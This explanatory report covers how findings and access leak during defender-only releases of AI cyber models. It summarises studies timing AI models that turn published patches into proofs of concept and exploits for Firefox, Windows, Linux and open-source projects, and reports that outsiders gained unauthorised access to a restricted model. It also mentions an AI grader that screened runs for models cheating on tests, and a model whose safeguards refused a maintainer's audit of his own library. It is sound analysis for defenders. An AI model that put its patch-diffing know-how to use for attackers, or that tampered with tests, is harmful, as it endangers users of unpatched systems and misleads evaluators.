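# How findings and capabilities leak during defender-only releases of AI cyber models

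## What a defender-only release is and what can leak from it

A defender-only release gives selected defenders early or exclusive access to an AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Most of these defenders are companies and public bodies whose software or networks many people depend on. They use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems while attackers still lack equally capable tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced such a release, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own programmes. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as the strategy the leading laboratories were converging on.

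The defender-only window is the period in which only these defenders may use the model or know what it has found. Flynn (2026) called it a "vital adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google's announcement of its programme. The window helps defenders only while the secrecy holds. If an attacker learns of a flaw on the tenth day of a ninety-day window, the defenders have had only ten days to repair it.

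### From discovery to installation

In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Cyber found a flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), V8's compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, the compiler could assume that the item existed and leave out the test for it. This could let an attacker read or overwrite memory outside the list.

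Knowledge of one specific flaw like this is a finding. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix is available, usually because the maker does not know about it. A finder who wants to demonstrate the flaw writes a proof of concept, an input that triggers it, for example by crashing the program, without giving control of the system. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. It can require much more than a proof of concept does. The V8 flaw let an attacker run code only inside a walled-off area. Someone who had learned only of that flaw would generally have needed a second one to get out of V8's own memory enclosure, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one of those too.

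OpenAI's researchers checked both findings, then reported them to Google through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and withholds the details until a fix exists. An agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date is called an embargo. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company also withheld the details of its own unfixed findings and published only a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but it lets anyone check later that the text existed.

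The maker then writes a fix, which creates another way for the flaw to leak because the fix shows where it was. Comparing software before and after a fix to learn what the flaw was is called patch diffing. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, the corrected lines may be public before users can install the update that contains them. Some makers publish silent fixes, which they do not label as security fixes. These may draw less attention, but the changed lines can still be read.

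When the vendor releases the update, the flaw normally has a CVE, a public identifier (CVE-2026-15903 for the V8 flaw). It is now an N-day, a disclosed flaw that the vendor has fixed but that remains on systems without the update. The Hacker News (2026) dates Google's fix to mid-July, and OpenAI described the flaw publicly on 10 August, so Chrome users had about four weeks to update first.

A fix protects a system only once it is installed there. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given system. It can be hours for a browser that updates itself and months for a hospital's server. An end-of-life product no longer gets security updates from its maker, so its patch gap never closes.

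Capable models have sped up the first step of this path much more than the others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page shows a similar pattern in open-source software, with 1,885 issues identified in 65 projects, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted by maintainers. These figures do not give an exact backlog, because one patch can settle several issues and some issues will turn out to be false alarms. But accepted fixes amount to only about a quarter of the issues, and every real flaw that remains unfixed is a finding that somebody has to keep secret.

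### Who gets what in late 2026

A recipient is an organisation or person with early access to a model, a finding or a fix. The recipient pool is all recipients, including the staff and contractors who can access what the developer or finder shared. The three large programmes choose their recipients quite differently.

| Programme and tier | Who may have it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals; no default limit on users | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of suspected flaws |
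| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, enterprises, governments | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus specialised cyber models |
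| Google, Fairwind | Vetted partners, for their internal security teams only | "Gemini for cyber" models, for a set of the partners |

Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which consists of the three tiers in the table, replaced Glasswing, and Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. If all of the roughly 200 members filled their 25 seats, about 5,000 people could use the models at that level, not counting those who only read the results.

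Vetted organisations that use Anthropic's restricted model mostly gain freedom from the safeguards on its public one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that the current restricted version is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more broadly with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that, with the previous version, Anthropic expected to keep diverting requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and exploit generation from Fable to its Opus models.

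OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May and split it into Blue and Red on 10 August. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around Sol, but the model itself still refused, so OpenAI had to train a different one. OpenAI has since changed what Blue and Red include. Its current help page lists GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest general models, with standard safeguards under Blue and fewer refusals only under Red. Red approval does not include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval. OpenAI announced that model in November and, according to The Vanguard USA, claimed it had found large numbers of flaws.

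Google began with a narrow pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on 21 July and reserved for governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). Fairwind followed on 2 September with a successor model and more than 650 partners. Google has since used the programme as a first stage for releasing its general models. Gemini 4 Argon went to Fairwind defenders before paying customers, and Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned a version without cyber guardrails for those defenders and its own teams. Gemini 4 Carbon, the next model, also went to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* dates that preview to 28 October, 13 days before the wide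 release was announced on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) similarly gives the gap as two weeks.

All three developers try to stop recipients from passing access on. OpenAI forbids resale and any use by third parties. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out a similar ban, background checks on applicants and a duty to track which employees use the model. Anthropic requires a separate approval before a security firm may work for clients. Under its managed-service option, the client receives finished results and never prompts the model. For Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, devices under its own control, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. The protection from this attestation depends on how well the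 organisation maintains those measures.

### Four kinds of leak

Seat limits and login rules control who may prompt a model, but they do little to protect a finding once a recipient has written it into a bug report and sent it to the software's maker.

A leaked finding concerns one flaw in one piece of software. The defenders of that software lose their head start on that flaw but keep it on every other flaw. The attacker still has to turn the finding into an attack, which may mean building an exploit or looking for a second flaw to combine with the first. Once a system's owner installs the fix, the finding is useless against that system.

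A thief who steals a finished exploit or attack tool doesn't have to build it, so even people who could never have built one can use it. This adds more to the damage when exploits are hard to write, and the models are making them easier to write. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished research in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. That is a customer testimonial that OpenAI chose for its own launch, not a measurement. But if it is even roughly typical, a finding without an exploit is nearly as dangerous as a finished exploit when the person who has it also has a strong model.

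Leaked access to the model differs from a leaked finding because the attacker can keep producing findings and exploits, and can choose the targets. Glasswing's early figures allow a crude estimate of the scale. More than 10,000 serious flaws among about 50 partners is an average of over 200 each. An intruder would probably find fewer, without a partner's budget, private source code or freedom to run the model openly for weeks. Even at a tenth of that average, defenders would lose their head start on about 20 flaws, compared with one for a leaked finding. Revoking the account stops the intruder from producing more but does not take back what they have already learned. Outsiders have already gained this kind of access, using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

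The last kind is the knowledge that something can be done. OpenAI disclosed in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel", the core of such a system. An attacker could use the flaws to gain higher privileges, but OpenAI did not identify them or the kernel. A reader could not exploit any of the flaws from that statement alone, but could conclude that searching the well-known kernels with a good model would be worthwhile. Such a hint shortens someone's search by removing the doubt about whether there is anything to find, though it is hard to say by how many days.

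### The effective window

The effective window is the part of the defender-only window that passes before an attacker holds the same finding or a comparable capability. Let sharing begin at time 0 and let the developer plan wide release for time R. Attackers may succeed by several routes: by reading a published fix, through a recipient who talks, with a stolen login. Call the times at which these routes would bring success A1, A2 and so on. The effective window E is then the smallest of all these numbers:

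E = min(R, A1, A2, …)

A system that its owner protects at time D is exposed for D − E days, or not at all if D comes before E.

In a hypothetical case, the developer plans a 90-day window. On day 40 the fix for one flaw becomes visible in a public code repository, and by day 41 an attacker has used it to develop an exploit. The effective window is therefore 41 days. The software's maker releases the update on day 58, and by day 65 it is installed on 90% of machines. A machine updated on day 65 has been exposed for 24 days, even though the planned window still has 25 days left. An owner who installs the update as soon as it is released is still exposed for 17 days and could not have shortened that by updating. The slowest 10% of machines are exposed for more than 24 days.

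How long a machine is exposed depends on when its owner installs the update and when an attacker first has a working exploit. Suppose the maker had released the update on day 40, together with the visible fix, and owners had taken the same seven days to install it. A machine updated on day 47 would have been exposed for 6 days. Now suppose the maker keeps the original schedule, but a recipient's employee passes the finding to an attacker who has a working exploit by day 12. The effective window shrinks to 12 days, the machine updated on day 65 is exposed for 53, and the visible fix on day 40 makes no difference to that attacker. Closing one leak route therefore extends the window only until the next-earliest route gives an attacker a working exploit.

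Sometimes R is the smallest number. If the example used Carbon's 13 days instead of the 90 and nothing else changed, wide release would come before the fix was visible, and the exposure would be 52 days. This assumes that the public can get from the model what defenders got, which safeguards are meant to prevent. It is unclear how reliable those safeguards are. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for the general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it announced Fable 5, a public Mythos-class model that blocks some high-risk requests. A way around such blocks would count as another A.

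A rival's model with similar capabilities would also end the defenders' head start. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027 at the latest, even if no recipient leaks anything.

The formula is simple but hard to apply. Each finding has its own effective window, but a leak of access can cut many windows short at once. The values of A are rarely known in time to be useful, because an attacker who has learned of a flaw has good reason to keep quiet. The first attack that investigators can date shows only that the window had closed by then.

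## How AI models turn released patches into exploits: the Firefox and Windows tests

One of these routes is for an attacker to use a published fix to work out how to exploit software that hasn't been updated. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory by giving an AI model the fix and the unfixed version, then timing how long it takes to produce an exploit. When Anthropic ran such a test on Firefox and Windows fixes in 2026, its best model took hours to do what had usually taken experts weeks.

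### What a fix reveals

Patch diffing is easiest with source code, because a standard tool lists every line that the fix removed or added. Suppose the only change is a new line that rejects file names longer than 64 characters. An attacker can infer that the old version accepts longer names and probably has no room for them. The commit message, the programmer's note on the change, may confirm the guess. Maintainers often add a test to keep the flaw from coming back, and that test may contain an input that triggers it.

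Makers of closed software such as Windows publish only compiled programs, which contain machine instructions instead of source code. Compiling strips out variable names, comments and much of the structure. An attacker has to use tools to reconstruct something like source code from the versions before and after an update, often with errors, and then compare the results. An update usually contains many changes unrelated to security, so the attacker also has to pick out the security fix.

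After finding the flaw, the attacker still has to build a proof of concept and then an exploit, and many crashes don't let the attacker take control of the program.

Few people can do all this, and it used to take them a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of 8 June, cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix's network equipment, took about two weeks. The study's other example, the WannaCry worm of 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, but it is a poor measure of patch diffing because it used an exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had already leaked.

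In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, described the problem of automatically generating an exploit for an unknown flaw, given a program and the patched version that removes the flaw. The researchers did this for five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update. It often took minutes or less, according to the abstract reproduced by CGISecurity (2008). The paper concluded that Microsoft should redesign Windows Update, because it delivered patches to different users over a long period, and an attacker who received a patch early could attack everybody still waiting for it.

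Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the paper it was criticizing had not produced working exploits. It argued that getting from a patch to a working exploit takes many steps, and that the paper had automated one of them, and only in certain cases. The paper's "exploits" were closer to proofs of concept. This distinction still matters when comparing the 2026 results, because models produce proofs of concept far more often than working exploits.

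### Eighteen Firefox fixes

Xiao and colleagues ran their Firefox test on 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, the browser's JavaScript engine. Mozilla had shipped 15 of them in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 on 24 March. The researchers chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to apply them, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw before Firefox users install the fix can probably do the same with most other software.

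The model worked in a Linux sandbox with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It received the changed lines of source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two builds of SpiderMonkey, one from the release before the fix and one from the release containing it. The researchers withheld the maintainers' test included in the fix, Mozilla's advisory, and Mozilla's restricted bug report, including the input that the flaw's discoverer had submitted. Unlike a real attacker, the model could not read the public test, but it also did not have to find the security fix among all the other changes to Firefox.

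A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old build but not the fixed one, which ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. Six Claude models each had three attempts at each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to Glasswing members, succeeded on 14. Its first proof of concept took about 12 minutes. Thirteen were ready within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, succeeded on 11, and the older Opus 4.5 succeeded on two.

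To measure consistency, Xiao and colleagues then gave the three strongest models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview solved seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The next task was to turn the crashes into exploits. Each model started from its own proofs of concept and again had three attempts. An exploit counted if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and if it failed on the fixed build. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all of them in roughly 12 hours, including the time for the proofs of concept. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the remaining two models none. These times are based on the fastest attempt for each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts in parallel to match them.

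### Twenty-one Windows fixes, without source code

The Windows test used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after all the tested models' training data ended. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account gain more privileges. The models had no source code. They received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public list of function names, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory on the flaw.

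Each model could test its programs on a live Windows Server machine running the vulnerable version. To count as a full exploit, a program had to start from a low-privilege account and gain SYSTEM, the highest privilege level in Windows. The researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine, and a separate AI grader checked for cheating and for exploits that relied on a different bug.

Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in model usage. Opus 4.8 crashed it through 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each. The gap was much wider on full exploits, where Mythos Preview built eight and the other models built none. In some attempts, Opus 4.8 produced several of the necessary parts but could not combine them. Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000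 each.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those, and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. The ratings measure how likely exploitation is, so a proof of concept that only causes a crash does not show that a rating was wrong. But organisations use the ratings to decide which updates can wait, and Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft calibrated them to human researchers.

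### Hours of work, days of waiting

The Firefox fixes became public in Mozilla's code repository a median of 19 days before the releases that contained them. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had all eight exploits within the first half-day, leaving more than 18 days to use them before ordinary users could install the fixes. Xiao and colleagues calculated this from their timings rather than observing it, because they used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Real attackers have also exploited flaws between the public fix and the update, as the next section describes.

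Microsoft publishes most of its fixes at the same time as the updates that contain them, so the delay comes from installation. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations, as an example of fairly quick patching. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11. In the formula above, A for such a flaw is a matter of hours and D can be as late as day 11, so nearly all of that time is exposure.

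The study concludes that one person can now turn a month of patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon", for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Its own results fall somewhat short of that. The Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, the Windows exploits cost $15,700, and in both tests more than half of the flaws yielded no exploit. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, and small criminal groups can afford the $2,000 price.

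### Tests by other researchers

The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* suggested that models from other companies probably had similar abilities. In November 2026, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, a group from four universities, published *CYBERBINGYM*, which tested some of these models on 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and react to the results, received only the compiled program from before and after the fix, without source code, an advisory or function names. The two versions often differed by much more than the security fix, with a median difference of about 1,000 lines of source code across 30 files.

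The researchers counted a flaw as "recovered" if the agent submitted an input that triggered the fault in the old version but not in the fixed one. They counted the target as exploited if the agent also broke into a separate machine running the old program and read a secret there. They reviewed the records of the successful attempts by hand and rejected any in which the agent had obtained the secret by tampering with the test.

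OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, recovered 88 of the 100 flaws and exploited 20 targets. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 recovered 85 and exploited six. Kimi Code with Kimi K3, an open-weight model anyone can download, recovered 64 and exploited none. Codex averaged about two hours and $28 per task, so its 20 exploits cost roughly $140 each, counting failures. That is far below the $2,000 for a Windows exploit, but most of these programs are much smaller than the Windows kernel, and the main test left out standard protections.

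To find out how much the patch itself contributed, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the fixed version. Codex produced exploits for five tasks (25%) with it and two (10%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test, Codex attempted 20 tasks three times, exploiting an average of 11.7% per run and 25% across the three runs. The effect on recovery is more convincing, since Codex recovered 18 of the 20 flaws with the fixed version and only 11 without it. The fixed version helped Codex locate the flaw and check whether an input affected only the old version.

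The records of successful attacks also suggest that the patches helped. In 17 of 26 successful runs by Codex and Claude, differences between the two versions led the agent directly to the flaw it later exploited. In seven more, the patch influenced the search less directly. In four of those seven, Codex judged the patched flaw to be of little use to an attacker and looked for a better one in the same program. GPT-5.6 itself classified the runs, so these figures deserve less weight than the success counts.

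An earlier study, *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026), covered Linux, whose source code is public. It gave an agent the fixes for 100 kernel flaws from a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate exploits. All the flaws were therefore known to be exploitable, but the agent only had to produce a crash. The stronger of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, succeeded on 56 in one run and the weaker one on 47. Repeated runs raised the stronger model's total to 64. Its average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4, and no success took longer than 34 minutes.

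Pu and colleagues checked whether the models were remembering published exploits. The stronger model reproduced 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed later, a difference that is not statistically significant. It reproduced only 29% of the flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations, compared with 64% of the rest.

They also removed the commit messages and left only the changed code. The share of flaws the stronger model reproduced fell from 56% to 39%. This drop is a rough guide to how much a silent fix, released without an explanation, hinders such an agent.

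Defenders' delays are especially long in Linux. A fix goes first into the main version of the kernel, where anyone can read it, then into older supported versions, and then into the systems people run, such as Ubuntu and Android. Pu and colleagues note that this process often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

### Why the success rates differ

The best result in each test looks like this:

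| Test and model | What the model had | Proofs of concept | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox (Mythos Preview) | Changed source code, both versions | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows kernel (Mythos Preview) | Both compiled versions, function names, advisory | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 53 projects (GPT-5.6) | Both compiled versions | 88 of 100 (88%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
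| Pu and colleagues, Linux kernel (GPT-5.1 Codex Max) | Changed source code, commit message, old version | 56 of 100 (56%) | Not tested |

The two tests on compiled programs had the highest proof-of-concept rates, so withholding the source code seems to have given little protection at that stage. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in almost every other way too. GPT-5.1 is an older model than the others, and Google's programme attracts difficult kernel flaws, about a quarter of which depend on timing. Xiao and colleagues counted a flaw as solved if any of three attempts worked, while the other two studies' figures come from a single run per flaw.

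Exploit rates are even harder to compare. Each collection contains an unknown number of flaws that cannot give an attacker control, however good the model is. Wijayadi and colleagues also accepted exploits that used a flaw other than the patched one, whereas Anthropic's tests did not. Counting only the runs in which the patch led directly to the exploited flaw lowers Codex's score from 20 to 13.

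All of these tests fall well short of an attack on a real organisation. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker must still find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against SpiderMonkey running on its own, but in the complete browser they would be the first part of a longer chain, much like the V8 flaw in Chrome. The kind of Windows exploit tested is useful only to someone who already has an account or a program running on the machine.

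The Mythos Preview results also come from the company that built the model, which gains commercially from the model's reputation. Wijayadi and colleagues independently support the general finding, but they used other models and found lower exploit rates. Both groups ran their main tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Wijayadi and colleagues got this access through the developers' trusted-access programmes, the same kind of arrangement that defenders use. For now, the people best able to turn patches into exploits are therefore those given restricted models and anyone who obtains their access. Outsiders with Kimi K3 can already produce many of the crashes but, on this evidence, very few of the exploits.

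### Shorter gaps and harder targets

Mozilla has responded by moving its small updates between major versions from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are equally likely to become public on any day of the week, and each goes into the next update, the average wait is about three and a half days. That is far shorter than 19 days, but still seven times as long as Mythos Preview needed for all eight exploits. Software makers who send updates to users in stages face the problem that Brumley and his co-authors described in 2008. Staging keeps a faulty update from reaching everyone at once, but the last group to receive an update is now at greater risk than when exploits took weeks to develop.

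Another response is to make flaws harder to exploit, so that a visible fix is less useful to an attacker. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections such as stopping a program when part of its memory is found to have been overwritten. Codex still recovered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because Codex's results vary between runs and the test included only programs it had already exploited. The researchers also mention failures in the test service. Still, the drop is large, and in at least one recorded case a protection stopped an attack that had worked before. Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors.

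Maintainers could also try to reveal less in the fix. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, suggests removing the conditions an exploit depends on instead of correcting only the faulty line, or presenting the change as a routine clean-up. It thinks hiding the fix among unrelated changes no longer works, and the CyberBinGym results support this. Codex recovered 88% of the flaws even though a typical fix was among a thousand changed lines. A misleading commit message might work better, since honest ones helped the Linux agent so much. But users and administrators also read these messages, and they have less reason to install an update quickly if they believe it is only a clean-up.

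None of this helps equipment that receives updates rarely or never, such as many industrial controllers, which a later section takes up.

### The flaw beside the fix

A fix can also be incomplete. Someone who reads it then learns of a flaw that still works on updated machines, which makes it a new zero-day. In October 2026, the security firm Terra Security published data suggesting that this had become much more common. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched all published CVE records and the advisories reviewed by the code-hosting site GitHub for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or possible to bypass. According to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*, the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days jumped after March 2026 from below 0.5% to 2.3%, which Terra describes as a roughly eightfold rise.

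Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* describes two incomplete patches. In March, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube fixed a flaw by blocking links to private network addresses. Their check missed other ways of writing the same addresses, and closing the gaps took three more CVEs between May and August. Microsoft's case was more serious because APT28, a group linked to the Russian state, was already exploiting the Windows Shell flaw when Microsoft patched it in February. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch that could leak a user's hashed login credentials. Until Microsoft fixed this second flaw in April, even users who had installed the February update were exposed to it. The second flaw was also added to the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

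Fixes for flaws on that list later prove broken about four times as often as fixes for other flaws from the same makers. Yomtov attributes this to more people studying those patches and finding what they missed. The same explanation could account for much of the rise in 2026. More researchers with better models may be finding incomplete fixes that would previously have gone unnoticed, even if the fixes have not become worse. ITPro notes that the jump coincided with the announcements of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Terra did not attribute it directly to AI. Terra also has a commercial interest in the problem, since in August it launched a product that generates firewall rules to block an attack while the customer waits for a proper fix (Terra Security, 2026).

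The problem is older than these models. Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* quotes a researcher named Stone, who told the Enigma security conference that incomplete patches were letting attackers reuse known flaws. In some of the cases she described, attackers could make an exploit work again by changing a line or two of their code.

AI-written patches may give attackers more to exploit. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported in August 2026 on a test in which most AI-written patches failed to repair the flaw fully or introduced new ones. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, the researchers' own account of the test, says that cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back. If the results are even partly right, the hundreds of patches from programmes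 such as Daybreak need careful checking before release.

Yomtov advises developers to search their own fixes for bypasses before release, and to check whether each fix removes the cause of the flaw or only blocks the reported input. Maintainers with early access to a strong model can have it attack the draft fix during the embargo. After publication, maintainers and attackers are searching for bypasses at the same time.

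## Fixes published before the update, or never labelled: cohttp and libheif

An attacker who works from a published fix has the most time when users cannot install it yet. The Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before users could install them, though Firefox updates itself once a release is out. Most open-source projects have no automatic updater, so their fixes can be public for weeks or months before they reach the machines that need them. A fix that nobody labels as a security fix may never reach some of those machines.

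### Why the fix is public first

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project usually opens a pull request, a public proposal that shows which lines to add and remove. Other people comment on it, automatic checks run, and a maintainer accepts it. The next release may come days or weeks later, because maintainers like to group several changes into one version. A pull request for a security fix often includes a regression test, which is the maintainers' test for the flaw.

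Many users install the release through a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu instead of getting it from the project itself. A distribution is a large collection of programs whose maintainers make sure that they work together. To avoid breaking anything, the maintainers keep each program at roughly the same version for years and backport security fixes, which means copying only the corrected lines into the old version. Somebody has to recognise a change as a security fix before backporting it. Developers then use the distribution's packages to build container images, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. An image keeps its old libraries until somebody rebuilds it.

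Findings from restricted models take the same path once they concern open-source code, as the accepted Daybreak patches did.

### Probes within ten minutes

The shortest reported interval for this route comes from cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to serve web pages. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes handling a path traversal flaw in it as a maintainer. In a path traversal, an attacker puts "../" in a web address to request files outside the folder that the server is supposed to share. Web addresses can also contain coded characters, such as "%2e" for a dot and "%2f" for a slash, and a check that looks only for the plain form will miss the coded one.

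Madhavapeddy received the report privately through the trading firm Jane Street. Somebody had used Claude Fable, Anthropic's public model, to find the flaw. After discussing possible fixes with the reporter, he opened a public pull request so that more people would look at the change. He normally allows a few days for that and considers a release within a week or two reasonable. About ten minutes after he opened the pull request, his website was receiving requests with encoded traversal sequences.

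He released the fix in cohttp 6.3.0 on 22 August 2026. He does not date the pull request, but the report had arrived the week before, so the fix was public for at most two weeks before users could install it.

Madhavapeddy had also tested how much an attacker needed to know. Before studying the patch in detail, he asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Fable refused because of its safeguards, and he had no access through Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit against a server on his own machine in under a minute. The safeguards therefore stopped him from using Anthropic's model on the library he maintains, though an attacker could have used DeepSeek's as he did.

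He concludes that a rumour is now enough and that embargoes no longer protect users. His test supports a narrower claim, because he knew which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and path traversal is among the oldest and best-known kinds. Somebody who had heard only that "cohttp has a security problem" would have had more to search, though perhaps not much more, since the library is small.

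Madhavapeddy also cites a study by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions and 7% when it didn't. This result can also support embargoes, since the agent mostly failed without the descriptions. The gap has probably narrowed because models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but his single trial cannot show by how much.

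He also reports that attackers now exploit flaws on average seven days before the patch. Attackers who strike that early did not learn of the flaw from the released patch, so the average is little evidence about this route. His example of marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, is more relevant because the first attempt to exploit a flaw in it came nine hours after the advisory, although no public proof of concept existed.

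### Did anyone read the cohttp fix?

Madhavapeddy infers from the probes that automated watchers follow public repositories. This is plausible, because the requests matched the flaw and an attacker who had just read the pull request might well try its author's website first. But automated scanners have been trying encoded traversal sequences on every website they can find for many years, so the probes may have been unrelated to the pull request.

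The ten-minute gap is more surprising if such requests are normally rare. If a website receives ten a day at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given ten minutes is about 7%, so a coincidence would be unlikely. At 100 a day the chance is about 50%, and the timing would mean almost nothing. Counting such requests in the site's logs for the weeks before the pull request would help separate the two explanations. It would help even more to know whether the same addresses also probed other servers running cohttp, or whether the requests contained a detail that appears only in the fix.

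Ten minutes is therefore a possible value of A, the time at which an attacker succeeds by this route, rather than a measured one. The exploit that took under a minute is better evidence, because it shows that an attacker who read the pull request could have used it almost immediately. The attacker would then have had days before the release, during which no user could update.

### Fifty-one minutes with Drupal

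Drupal, the software behind many government and university websites, avoids this delay by publishing the fix and the update together. Its security team announced in *PSA-2026-05-18* (2026) that an important update would appear on 20 May between 17:00 and 21:00 UTC. The team withheld all details of the flaw and asked administrators to keep that time free because exploits might follow within hours or days.

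The security company Miggo used the release to test how quickly an exploit could follow. *The death of patch first* (2026) describes how Miggo's researchers told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to watch the Drupal versions due for an update, then went to dinner. The update arrived at 17:12. Claude compared the six new releases, found one change they shared, and narrowed it to 47 lines in three files. It then set up a copy of the old version to attack.

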